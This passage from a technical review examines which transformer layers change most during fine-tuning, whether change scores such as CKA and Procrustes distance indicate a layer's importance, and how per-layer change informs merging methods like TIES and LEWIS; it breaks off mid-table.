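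The final layer doesn't always change most. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a worked example in which CKA on 150 prompts was lowest at the third-to-last layer. The profile was almost identical across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds (correlation 0.99), so it is unlikely to be due to chance in training. The tendency for later layers to change most also applies more to hidden states than to attention. Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most varied with the model and the task.

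### Billa's 240 fine-tuning runs

Billa carried out the broadest test so far, with 240 runs on 15 models ranging from 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most were transformers, but two, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network), process text by updating a running state. All were trained on sentences from Wikipedia.

The core of the study is 190 runs on the nine smaller models. Each model had four or five training objectives. One was its own pretraining objective, masked-word prediction for the BERT family and next-token prediction for the rest. Another was restoring missing spans of text. Two more, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train a model to produce useful representations of whole sentences, and Billa groups them as contrastive objectives. The two BERT models had a fifth objective, predicting whether one sentence follows another.

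Billa combined each objective with five training methods:

- learning rates that shrink by 5% with each layer toward the input
- the same learning rate in every layer
- LoRA in every layer
- frozen normalisation weights, with everything else trainable
- a frozen bottom half of the network

For each run, Billa fitted a straight line to the change at the seven relative depths. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with both Procrustes distance and CKA. The exception, with a slope of −0.03, was CodeGen, a model for computer code, trained on Barlow Twins with frozen normalisation weights.

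Two of the five methods favour this result because they limit learning in the lower layers by design. One shrinks the learning rate from the top layer down, so the lowest layer learns at about 57% of the top layer's rate in a 12-layer model and about 31% in a 24-layer model. The other freezes the bottom half of the layers. These two methods account for 76 of the 190 runs, but 113 of the other 114 also had positive slopes, so the pattern doesn't depend on them. In BERT-base, masked-word prediction gave a slope of 0.257 with equal learning rates across layers and 0.265 with shrinking ones.

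The slope can be positive even when change drops between some depths. When Pythia-160m trained on SimCSE, its Procrustes distance was 0.13 at the first depth, between 1.14 and 1.18 from depth 0.40 to 0.90, and 0.57 at the output. The slope was still +0.42 because the distance at the first depth was so low. In Billa's tables, the final layer has the largest Procrustes distance in 174 of the 190 runs. Thirteen of the 16 exceptions come from Pythia and CodeGen.

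The trend held in larger models. Slopes for next-token prediction stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion weights, and between 0.13 and 0.17 in Pythia models of similar sizes. Billa used LoRA for models with more than two billion weights because memory was limited, so these models differ from the smaller ones in training method as well as size.

### How much of the change is in the final layer

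Billa also calculated the final layer's share of the total CKA change across the seven depths. If all seven had changed equally, each would have a share of 14%. The final layer's share ranges from 37% in RoBERTa to 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT. Billa describes the last two as "essentially binary". The table compares these shares with the final layer's shares of Procrustes distance. The CKA figures are averages over all objectives and training methods, while the Procrustes figures are ranges across objectives with shrinking learning rates.

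| Model | Final layer's share by CKA | By Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 37% | 21–27% |
| BERT-base | 41% | 27–29% |
| Pythia-160m | 47% | 9–28% |
| CodeGen-350M | 56% | 16–34% |
| BERT-large | 57% | 30–37% |
| RWKV-4-169m | 57% | 33–45% |
| Mamba-130m | 69% | 40–48% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98% | 57–62% |
| OPT-125m | 100% | 56–78% |

GPT-2 and OPT still have the most concentrated change by Procrustes distance, but a substantial part of it lies below the final layer. One reason the two measures differ is that CKA change is roughly proportional to the square of a small difference, so modest changes add almost nothing to the total. Squaring the Procrustes distances has a similar effect, raising the final layer's share for next-token prediction to 93% in GPT-2 and 87% in OPT.

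The rest of the gap probably comes from a few very large directions in the hidden states. At depth 0.90, GPT-2 trained on SimCSE and BERT-large trained on masked-word prediction had nearly the same Procrustes distance (0.361 and 0.359), but their CKA changes were 0.006 and 0.158.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) explains how this can happen. If one principal component holds almost all the variance, CKA reduces to the squared cosine similarity between the two models' first components, and the other components have almost no effect. The size of the effect fits GPT-2. Suppose one direction held 93.5% of the variance and stayed the same, while fine-tuning replaced the other 6.5% with unrelated variation. The Procrustes distance would be √(2 × 0.065), or 0.36, but CKA would fall by at most 0.005.

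A few directions also appear to control CKA in larger models, though only an analysis of its actual components could confirm this for GPT-2. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, compared neighbouring layers within Llama-2 chat models and found that CKA closely followed changes in the top three principal components on most datasets. The extreme shares for GPT-2 and OPT therefore reflect the dominant directions much more than the number of layers that adapted.

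### New objectives give steeper profiles

How steeply change rises toward the output depends partly on how different the new objective is from pretraining. Billa measured this difference before any fine-tuning. For each objective, Billa ran the same batches through the pretrained model and recorded the gradient at the last layer, which indicates how training on that objective would change the final hidden states. Billa defined the distance between two objectives as the Procrustes distance between their gradients.

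Within each model, Billa then ranked the objectives by their distance from pretraining and by their average slope. The two rankings were positively correlated in eight of nine models. With a simpler distance, based on the cosine similarity of the average gradients, the correlation was positive in all nine. In GPT-2, for example, the average slope was 0.47 for next-token prediction and 0.87 for SimCSE, the most distant objective.

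Each correlation rests on only four or five objectives, and the models shared the same training text, so nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it may sound. There were also exceptions, such as BERT-base, which had its steepest slope, 1.09, when judging whether sentences were consecutive, although this task was part of its pretraining and not its most distant objective. Its existing output component classified 88% of the inputs as consecutive when only half were. Correcting that bias pushed nearly all examples in the same direction, and Billa thinks this concentrated the change near the output.

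The Mamba results show that a distant objective doesn't necessarily cause much change if the model can't learn it. Restoring missing spans was Mamba's most distant objective by the cosine measure, but the training loss barely improved, and the slope was about the same as for next-token prediction.

### Do later layers just receive larger updates?

The error signal can weaken as it passes back from the output. Later layers would then receive larger weight updates than earlier ones and change more, regardless of their function. Merchant and colleagues suggested this in 2020.

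Weight measurements are consistent with the idea. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, the change in the attention weights was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last. Layers with larger weight changes also had lower cosine similarity between their activations before and after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.79). But weight change and activation change both increase with depth, so they would correlate even if one did not cause the other.

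Early layers can change least even when they have no useful features to preserve. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, trained a small image classifier from random weights and found that its early layers moved least from their starting point. This is a reason for caution about the popular alternative explanation that early layers change little because they hold general features that suit any task. Goerttler and Obermayer advise comparing any small change in early layers with another training setup before interpreting it.

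ALBERT can be used to test whether later layers change more because fine-tuning updates their weights more. It uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning changes them by the same amount at every depth. Yet Phang and colleagues found that activations in its later layers departed from those of the pretrained model, while activations in its early layers did not. Larger updates to later layers can't be the cause, at least in this model.

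Billa tested the explanation in five ordinary transformers with a method called equal-step training. After each training step, it rescales every layer's update ΔW so that

||ΔW|| / ||W|| = 0.001

where W stands for all the layer's weights before the step. The direction of the update stays the same, but every layer now moves by the same fraction of its own size. If the rising profile came only from unequal update sizes, it should disappear.

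The results depended on whether the layers used sequential or parallel blocks. In sequential blocks, the MLP receives the output of attention. In parallel blocks, both read the same hidden state and the layer adds their outputs. Each cell below gives the Procrustes slope with ordinary training, which used shrinking learning rates, followed by the slope with equal steps.

| Model | Blocks | Pretraining objective | Missing spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
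|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 / 0.238 | 0.234 / 0.239 | 0.546 / 0.668 | 0.639 / 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 / 0.296 | 0.187 / 0.385 | 0.332 / −0.233 | 0.304 / 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 / 0.605 | 0.438 / 0.595 | 0.849 / −0.006 | 0.648 / 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 / 0.000 | 0.179 / 0.018 | 0.418 / −0.106 | 0.283 / −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 / 0.160 | 0.314 / 0.162 | 0.397 / −0.146 | 0.278 / −0.159 |

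The slopes stayed positive in 10 of the 12 sequential cases and, by Billa's count, in 2 of the 8 parallel ones. Billa counts Pythia's slope of 0.018 as flat. Many of the sequential slopes became steeper, so unequal updates can't be the main cause of the positive slopes in the sequential cases.

The contrast between block types did not hold in larger models. When Billa repeated the test for next-token prediction with one larger model of each kind, the slope fell from 0.296 in OPT-125m to 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, and rose from 0 in Pythia-160m to 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results show that the difference between block types isn't fixed, but not how it changes with size.

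Equal-step training also altered some models much more than ordinary fine-tuning did. At depth 0.40 in Pythia-160m, next-token prediction gave a Procrustes distance of 0.088 with ordinary training and 0.956 with equal steps. The equal-step profile rose to this peak and fell to 0.479 at the output, so it has a slope of zero despite a large hump in the middle. A model that has changed this much may not help explain why ordinary fine-tuning changes some layers more than others.

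The contrastive results have a similar problem. In OPT trained on SimCSE, every depth except the last had a distance between 1.12 and 1.19, out of a maximum of 1.41. The early layers already differed so much from the originals that they left little room for distance to increase with depth. Billa's explanation is that early layers in next-token models normally receive almost no signal from these objectives, and equal-step training amplifies that weak signal into noisy updates.

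The two columns also differed in other ways. In the equal-step runs, every layer had the same learning rate before rescaling, and BERT trained for one pass through the data instead of three. The difference in learning rates probably mattered little, because BERT's ordinary slopes were similar with and without the reduction.

Billa notes further limits. The same relative change in weights can affect what two layers do very differently, and the control doesn't adjust for that. Only two of the study's five small models have parallel blocks, and those two also differ from the others in training data and size. The study also leaves out instruction tuning, training on human feedback and models that process images.

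### Change inherited from lower layers

Even with perfectly equal updates, a layer's output can change because its input changed. Let f be a layer's computation in the pretrained model and f* the same layer's computation after fine-tuning. The layer receives the hidden state h in the pretrained model and h* in the fine-tuned one. Its outputs are

pretrained: h + f(h)

fine-tuned: h* + f*(h*)

Subtracting the first from the second, and then adding and subtracting f(h*), gives

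change in output = (h* − h) + [f*(h*) − f(h*)] + [f(h*) − f(h)]

The first term is the change in the input, which passes straight through. The last term is the pretrained layer's response to that altered input, which would occur even if fine-tuning had not changed this layer. Only the middle term is the layer's own change, because it compares the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the layer on the same input.

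Suppose a model has two layers and fine-tuning changes only the first. The starting state is (3, 0). Layer 1 adds (1, 0) to the state before fine-tuning and (1, 3) after. Layer 2 doubles the second number in both cases.

| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Cosine similarity | Change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After layer 2 | (4, 0) | (4, 6) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

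Layer 2 has more than twice the change score of layer 1, although its weights are unchanged. Its output changed by (0, 6). Half of that change was already in its input, and the other half came from applying the same weights to the new input, so layer 2's own change is zero. Min-max scaling of the before-after similarities would give layer 1 a redundancy score of 1 and layer 2 a score of 0, so layer 1 would look dispensable even though it is the only layer that fine-tuning changed.

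Billa's runs with a frozen bottom half show that inheritance also happens in real models. The frozen layers' outputs changed even though their weights did not, so the change must have come from the trainable token embeddings below them. In BERT-base trained on masked-word prediction, the Procrustes distance at depth 0.40 was 0.090 with these layers frozen, compared with 0.113 when they were trained with shrinking learning rates and 0.135 with equal ones.

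Change inherited from the embeddings could therefore account for most of the change at that depth. The comparison is only approximate, because the embeddings may move further when the layers above them can't adapt. The inherited part also depends on the training objective. When BERT-base learned to judge whether sentences were consecutive, the distance at the same depth was 0.065 with the layers frozen, compared with 0.322 and 0.623 when they could train.

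Relative change doesn't have to rise with depth just because each layer inherits earlier changes. If every layer added a change of the same size in an unrelated direction, the total difference would grow with the square root of the number of layers. The hidden state grows at roughly the same rate in a newly initialised transformer, so the relative change could stay level. It would rise if the layers' own changes got larger with depth, or if later layers amplified earlier changes, as layer 2 does in the example. Such amplification may occur in ALBERT, where every layer has the same weights.

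Equal-step training can't separate these possibilities because it controls the size of each layer's update but not the change in activations that a layer inherits from earlier layers. A slope that remains under equal-step training could still come from later layers passing on and amplifying those earlier changes.

Isolating a layer's own change, by feeding both versions of it the same input, takes three steps:

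1. Run the fine-tuned model on the probe set and save the hidden state entering each layer.
2. Give each saved state to both the pretrained and the fine-tuned version of that layer.
3. Compare the two updates, f(h*) and f*(h*), before adding them to the hidden state.

The last step matters because adding the same large-norm hidden state to both updates would push their cosine similarity toward 1, even if the updates were very different. Recording the size of the difference relative to the hidden state also helps, because even a complete change in a tiny update may have little effect.

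Using the pretrained model's hidden states instead may give a different answer, since a layer's new behaviour might appear only on inputs that the fine-tuned layers below it produce. The fine-tuned model's states are better for studying layer reversion, because when a single layer is reverted, it receives exactly h* and its output changes by f(h*) − f*(h*), which is the layer's own change with the sign reversed.

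*TuCo* (2025) uses a closely related idea to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a particular prompt. It splits the fine-tuned model's computation exactly into a pretraining component and a fine-tuning component. *TuCo* proves that the relative size of the two limits how far apart the final hidden states of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can be. If the fine-tuning component is small at every layer, changes inherited from earlier layers can't grow arbitrarily large by the output.

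## Whether the layers that change most are the ones that matter

Even when a layer's own computation has clearly changed, the change may have done nothing for the task. People who treat the change score as a measure of importance rely on four assumptions:

1. Low before-after similarity at a layer means that the layer's own computation changed.
2. The new task required that change.
3. Undoing the change would make the fine-tuned model worse.
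4. The model can do without the layers that did not change.

The first assumption fails when a layer mostly passes on changes from earlier layers. Several of the experiments below avoid this problem by comparing weights instead of activations. The other three assumptions concern the effect of a change, which can't be inferred from its size. Testing them requires freezing, reverting or deleting part of the network and measuring the effect on performance.

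### Changes the task did not need

A change in a hidden state affects the output only if something later in the network uses it. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two numbers, and fine-tuning turns the state (3, 1) into (3, −4). The cosine similarity between the two states is 0.32, which would count as a drastic change, but the output stays the same. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses the term "behavioral null-space" for directions in which activations can move without changing the network's behavior. Fine-tuning can cause this drift as a side effect, because a weight update that helps on one kind of input also shifts the activations on others.

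If a model learns a task equally well with part of the network frozen, that part did not have to change. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, ran this test on types of weights rather than layers. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. One run trained all the weights, and another trained only the token embeddings, the output head, the normalisation weights and the attention output projections, which turn the result of attention into an update to the hidden state. They evaluated the resulting models on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

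| Parts trained | Trainable weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Embeddings, head, normalisation | 1.5 billion | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| The same plus output projections | 3.2 billion | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| Everything | 32.8 billion | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

Freezing the MLPs and the rest of attention did not change the score on AIME, but lowered it by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and by 7.1 points on GPQA. Whether a change was necessary therefore depends on what the fine-tuned model is used for.

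The same experiment gives some support to the idea that the largest changes matter. Shao and Wu chose the output projections because these had changed at least twice as much as any other type of weight in a related pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from it. But they never froze the output projections while training everything else, so the model might have learned to reason equally well without changing them.

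### What happens when a change is undone

Freezing a layer and reverting it can lead to different conclusions about whether its change matters. If a layer is frozen during training, the other layers can learn to compensate. Reversion happens after training, when the other layers have adapted to the changed layer and may depend on it. Reverting a layer can therefore hurt performance a lot even if the model could have learned the task without changing that layer.

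The most direct evidence on individual layers comes from *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The experiment restored the original Llama's output projection in one layer at a time, then measured the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems. Restoring it in an early or middle layer lowered the score by up to 0.06, while restoring it in a later layer had less effect.

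A ranking by before-after similarity would normally predict the opposite, since hidden states usually change most in the later layers. But the experiment reverted only one matrix per layer, so changes to the MLPs in later layers might still have been important.

Zhao and colleagues swapped larger blocks of layers between the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. With the base model's output head in place, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

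These differences are too small to rank the blocks. Even with all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, a single accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.004. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, so fine-tuning may have added little that a swap could remove. A reversion test is informative only on a task where the fine-tuned model clearly beats the pretrained one.

How much an update appears to matter also depends on how performance is measured. Reverting the value and output projections in Liao and colleagues' chart-reading CLIP model did not reduce its accuracy, but it lowered the average margin, the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer, from 7.6 to 6.1. The update had been contributing, but the margin was large enough that removing the update caused no extra errors. On photographs of aircraft, where the fully tuned model was right only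 74% of the time, the same reversion lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

Their results also show that a small change can contribute a lot. Updates that changed the combined value and output weights by only about 1% of their original size on average recovered most of the chart model's gain on their own. The MLP updates alone also recovered most of it. A layer that looks almost identical before and after fine-tuning may therefore hold an update sufficient for much of the task.

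Another way to test a change is to copy the changed weights into the pretrained model. Shao and Wu did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, replacing one type of weight in every layer with the corresponding weights from a reasoning model trained from it. Replacing the output projections raised its AIME score from 0.067 to 0.200 (from two correct answers to six on a 30-problem exam), close to the reasoning model's 0.233. Replacing the MLPs reduced the score to zero and made the model repeat itself senselessly.

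The MLPs' changes may still have been useful, because the new MLPs had learned to work with other weights that the transplant left behind. In models with seven billion weights, transplanting the output projections no longer helped much either, which Shao and Wu attribute to a mismatch in the normalisation weights. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that a change doesn't carry an ability, though a successful one is good evidence that it does.

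### Layers that did not change can still be indispensable

A layer that doesn't change during fine-tuning can still be necessary. For example, if a fine-tuning run stops before its first step, the two models are identical and every layer has a before-after similarity of exactly 1, but the model would not work if all those layers were deleted.

A layer may already compute something the new task needs, in which case fine-tuning doesn't have to change it. If its activations are very similar before and after fine-tuning, that is a reason to consider freezing the layer or reverting it, since both keep the pretrained version, but it is not a reason to delete the layer. This holds even if every change elsewhere in the network originated in the layer where it was measured and was necessary for the new task.

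Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested the effect of deleting one layer before and after further training. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in four versions: a base model, an instruction-tuned model, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They deleted the layer by setting all its attention and MLP weights to zero, so it added nothing to the hidden state. They did not replace any layer with its counterpart from another version.

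Deleting certain layers cut accuracy on mathematics problems by 60% to 80%. These were mainly layers 15 and 18 of 32 (counting from zero) in Llama and layer 23 in Qwen. The same layers were critical in all four versions, across two sets of problems and five levels of difficulty.

On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no single layer stood out in this way, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%. Qwen could still write fluently without layer 23, but deleting one of the first layers made the models stop producing coherent text.

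The critical layers were already critical in the base models, so they must have become critical during pretraining. Llama's critical layers are near the middle of the network, where hidden states usually change less during fine-tuning than near the output. Nepal and colleagues did not measure before-after similarity, so layers 15 and 18 may have changed unusually much in their models, but that change could not explain why the base model depends on them.

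Nepal and colleagues looked for a sign of critical layers within each model. They grouped the tokens of a long mathematics prompt by their hidden states at every depth and compared each grouping with the one after the first layer. The grouping differed most from that first one around the critical layers, while on factual questions it hardly changed at any depth. Each comparison involves only one model, so it is closer to input-output similarity than to before-after similarity. They used a single prompt per task and call the analysis exploratory.

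*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* also found that fine-tuning can build on what pretraining supplied, in this case for a more specific skill: entity tracking, the ability to follow which properties belong to which things in a text. Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at it than the original model, but they relied on a mechanism the original already used.

### Comparing change with importance

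Li and colleagues measured both how much each layer changed and how much it contributed to the finished model. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, which range from 124 million to seven billion weights. There were two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation from English to French. They measured change in three ways:

- **Attention divergence.** For each token, an attention head spreads its attention over the tokens up to that point in proportions that add up to 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, shows how far fine-tuning shifted those proportions. The score for a layer is the average over its heads.
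- **Layer-wise decoding.** The hidden state from each layer goes straight to the model's output head, as if it were the final layer. The quality of the resulting answer shows how much of the solution is readable at that depth, before and after fine-tuning.
- **CKA.** This compares the hidden states of the two models directly, without using the output head.

To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching. In a transformer, the input to each attention head or MLP is built from the sum of what earlier components wrote to the hidden state. An edge is one of those contributions, from one particular component to a later one. The method estimates how much performance would suffer if a single edge carried the wrong information:

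1. Run the fine-tuned model on a normal input and record what every component sends to the others.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that lacks the key information. For sentiment, Li and colleagues masked the words that revealed the reviewer's opinion. For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked the whole English sentence.
3. On the normal input, calculate the gradient of the model's margin, which shows how sensitive the margin is to each number that the receiving component takes in.
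4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the normal and corrupted contributions, add up the products and average over inputs.

In symbols, the score of an edge is

S = |average of g · (a − a')|

where a and a' are the normal and corrupted contributions and g is the gradient. Suppose a component sends (2, 0) on the normal input and (0.5, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.2). The difference is (1.5, −1), so the score is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. Corrupting that edge alone should lower the margin by about 1.4. The method is fast because one gradient calculation covers all the edges at once, but it assumes that the margin responds in proportion to the change, which may be wrong for large changes.

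Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each model and task and added up the scores in each layer. To check the ranking, they ran the models with only those edges active, and the models kept at least 90% of their performance. Corrupting the information sent through those edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 edges chosen at random. The ranking picks out important edges, but corrupting random edges did so much damage that many edges outside the top 400 must matter too.

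Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than attention change was. Its normalised entropy, which is 0 if one layer holds all the importance and 1 if all layers hold equal amounts, was between 0.40 and 0.74. In a 32-layer model, that would equal an even spread over about 4 to 13 layers. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges, and Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with its importance.

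They base this central comparison on plots of the two quantities across layers and give no correlation coefficient for it. They do report coefficients for other questions. When they replaced the mask with a different filler word, the new edge scores for GPT-2 on sentiment had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.72 with the original ones, so the ranking is fairly robust to that choice. Also in GPT-2, the number of important edges two tasks shared had a correlation of 0.5 with how much training on one task harmed the other.

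The plots mainly compare importance with attention divergence, which can't detect a change inside an MLP. MLPs are prominent among the important components, so we should expect some mismatch. Layer-wise decoding has a different weakness, which is that an answer may be readable at a layer that doesn't cause the model to give it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* examines this distinction in vision models trained to count objects.

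*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Corrupted inputs carry this risk too, and replacing every word of a sentence with a mask, as in the translation test, is particularly unnatural.

The study's main limitation is that it measured importance only in the fine-tuned model, where a layer's importance includes what it learned in pretraining. A layer that was essential before fine-tuning and barely changed would have high importance and a low change score, even if the large changes in other layers also mattered. The study is good evidence against using the change score to find where a model performs a task, but it doesn't test whether the changes themselves mattered.

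A better test would compare the importance of each connection before and after fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* partly does this. It identifies the circuit for a task, the set of connections that carry it out, and sets each layer's LoRA rank by how much that layer's connections in the circuit changed. This improved results by 2.46% on average over standard LoRA with a similar number of trainable weights. The gain suggests that changes in a circuit are useful for deciding where to focus training, but it doesn't show what undoing those changes would do.

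In one experiment, Li and colleagues also froze the important components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task and tested it on the other. In all nine combinations they report, the model did 2% to 84% better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning. Changing important components can therefore harm other abilities, which is a reason to leave some of them alone. But they did not compare this with freezing the same number of other components, and freezing almost any part of a model might reduce forgetting.

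### Training only the parts that change most

The clearest evidence for using change as a guide to which layers matter comes from *Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning via Simple Parameter-Efficient Modification* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Its method, CLIPFit, fine-tunes only a small part of CLIP. In the text encoder, it trains certain bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. In the image encoder, it trains the LayerNorms, small components that standardise the activations and then rescale and shift them.

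During training on a collection of textures, the weights of the first LayerNorm, which comes before all the transformer layers, changed far more than those of the other LayerNorms, as measured by the squared difference before and after training. In a second experiment, only some of the LayerNorms were trained, using four images per class, while the others were frozen. The accuracies are averages over 11 datasets.

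| LayerNorms trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First only (changed most) | 76.22% |
| Twelfth only | 74.93% |
| Last only | 75.06% |
| Six that changed most | 77.03% |
| All | 77.18% |

Training the six LayerNorms that changed most was almost as good as training all of them. The comparison between single LayerNorms is harder to interpret. CLIPFit without LayerNorm training reached 75.94% when it used a loss term that keeps it close to the original CLIP, and 74.72% when it didn't. If the runs in the table included that term, as the 77.18% result did, training only the twelfth or the last LayerNorm was worse than training none.

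This experiment measured how much the weights changed, and a ranking by activations could be quite different. A large change in the first LayerNorm alters the input to every later layer, so before-after similarity might fall throughout the image half of the model. The experiment supports the general idea that training changes some parts more because they are more useful to train, but it doesn't validate a ranking by before-after similarity.

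*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that expands layers with additional trainable weights. After a trial run of ordinary fine-tuning, the method ranks layers by the size of their weight updates and expands only the top-ranked ones. Expanding nine or ten layers worked as well as expanding all of them, and reduced the trainable weights from about 60% of the full model to about 30%. This result alone does not show whether a different set of the same size would have worked equally well.

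The layers that change most are not always the best ones to train. In OLMo2, the layers near the output change most. Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo2-13B into ten equal blocks and trained LoRA corrections in one block at a time. On ToxiGen, a dataset about recognising toxic language, accuracy was highest when they trained the fifth block (0.477) and lowest when they trained the last (0.382). On grade-school mathematics, OLMo2-1B scored 0.135 when only its top fifth was trained, compared with 0.19 for LoRA in every layer.

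Position may explain these results better than the size of the change. In CLIP, the LayerNorm that changed most was at the beginning, where every later layer could use its new output. In OLMo2, the layers that changed most were at the end, with few or no layers after them to use their output. CLIP's last LayerNorm was also a poor choice. A fair test would compare layers at similar depths that changed by different amounts.

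### Which uses of the score the evidence supports

Each use of a redundancy score based on before-after similarity depends on a different claim about the layers it selects.

| Use | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing layers that changed little, then training again | The remaining layers can learn the task | Indirect support from CLIPFit and *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, which ranked by weight change |
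| Training only the layers that changed most | These layers are better to train than others | Mixed: CLIPFit for, Zhao and colleagues against |
| Reverting layers that changed little | The other updates are enough without theirs | Plausible, but small updates can carry much of the gain |
| Finding where the model performs a task | Fine-tuning changes the layers that do the work | Evidence against from Li and colleagues |
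| Deleting layers that changed little | The task doesn't need what they learned in pretraining | No support; Nepal and colleagues found layers that were critical before any further training |

Freezing is the safest use, because a wrong choice only limits what the model can learn, and the remaining layers may compensate. Reversion needs no further training, but it does need a check, which is to revert the layers with the highest redundancy scores, first one at a time and then together, and measure both the margin and the accuracy on the new task. Testing them together is necessary because if either of two updates can replace the other, both will look unnecessary when reverted separately.

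Reverting layers to their pretrained weights can save storage when several fine-tuned models share those layers, but only deleting layers makes a model faster. A score showing that fine-tuning barely changed a layer is not enough to justify deleting it; one first has to test the model without that layer.

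## Choosing which updates to keep and which layers to train

Reverting a layer removes its whole update, but model merging can keep part of it. Merging starts from finished models, so comparing activations before and after fine-tuning takes only a few runs over a probe set. The comparison is harder to use in selective fine-tuning, which trains only some of the layers, because the fine-tuned model doesn't exist when the layers are chosen.

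### Task vectors and TIES merging

For models fine-tuned from the same starting point, the simplest merge is:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + ...

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, each τ is a task vector, and each λ scales one model's task vector. Adding task vectors needs no training, but the updates can interfere. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.4 in one model and lowered it by 0.4 in another, the two changes cancel when added, and the weight stays at its pretrained value.

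TIES merging, introduced in 2023, reduces interference in three steps:

1. Keep only the largest entries of each task vector and set the rest to zero. The share of entries kept is the density.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining updates and note the sign of the total.
3. Average the updates that have this sign and ignore the others.

Suppose two task vectors are (0.6, −0.1, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.05, 0.5), and the density is two thirds. Trimming leaves (0.6, 0, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0, 0.5). The total for the first weight is positive, so merging keeps only 0.6. The updates to the third weight agree in sign and average 0.4. The merged update is (0.6, 0, 0.4).

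DARE, another common method, discards entries at random and scales up the rest. Both methods normally keep the same fraction of entries in every layer, whereas LEWIS varies it.

### How LEWIS sets the density of each layer

LEWIS, which Chopra and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025, calculates densities from the average length of each layer's activations:

1. Run 15 examples from the target benchmark's training data through the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, and record the average norm of the activations at each layer.
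2. Take the absolute difference between the two models' norms at each layer.
3. Divide each difference by the sum of the differences, so that the layers' shares add up to 1.
4. Clip the shares, which means raising any below a lower bound to that bound and reducing any above an upper bound.
5. Keep a denser part of the task vector in layers with larger values.

Suppose four layers have average norms of 10, 20, 40 and 80 in the pretrained model and 10, 21, 42 and 87 in the fine-tuned one. The differences are 0, 1, 2 and 7, and the shares are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With bounds of 0.5 and 0.8, the densities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The norms of the second and third layers both grew by 5%, but the third layer's share is twice as large because its pretrained norm was twice as large. Hidden-state norms usually increase with depth, so this score favours later layers even when the relative change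 is equal.

Chopra and colleagues merged two sizes of Google's Gemma with their instruction-tuned versions, and Llama 3.1 8B with MathCoder, a model trained for mathematics. They tested the Gemma merges on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and the Llama merges on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows the share of problems solved, counting only the first attempt for MBPP and using the more lenient method of extracting answers for GSM8K.

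| Model or merge | Llama 3.1 8B and MathCoder | Gemma-2b | Gemma-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 0.4943 | 0.2746 | 0.4881 |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 0.6300 | 0.3446 | 0.5490 |
| TIES, density 0.5 in every layer | 0.5625 | 0.3508 | 0.5324 |
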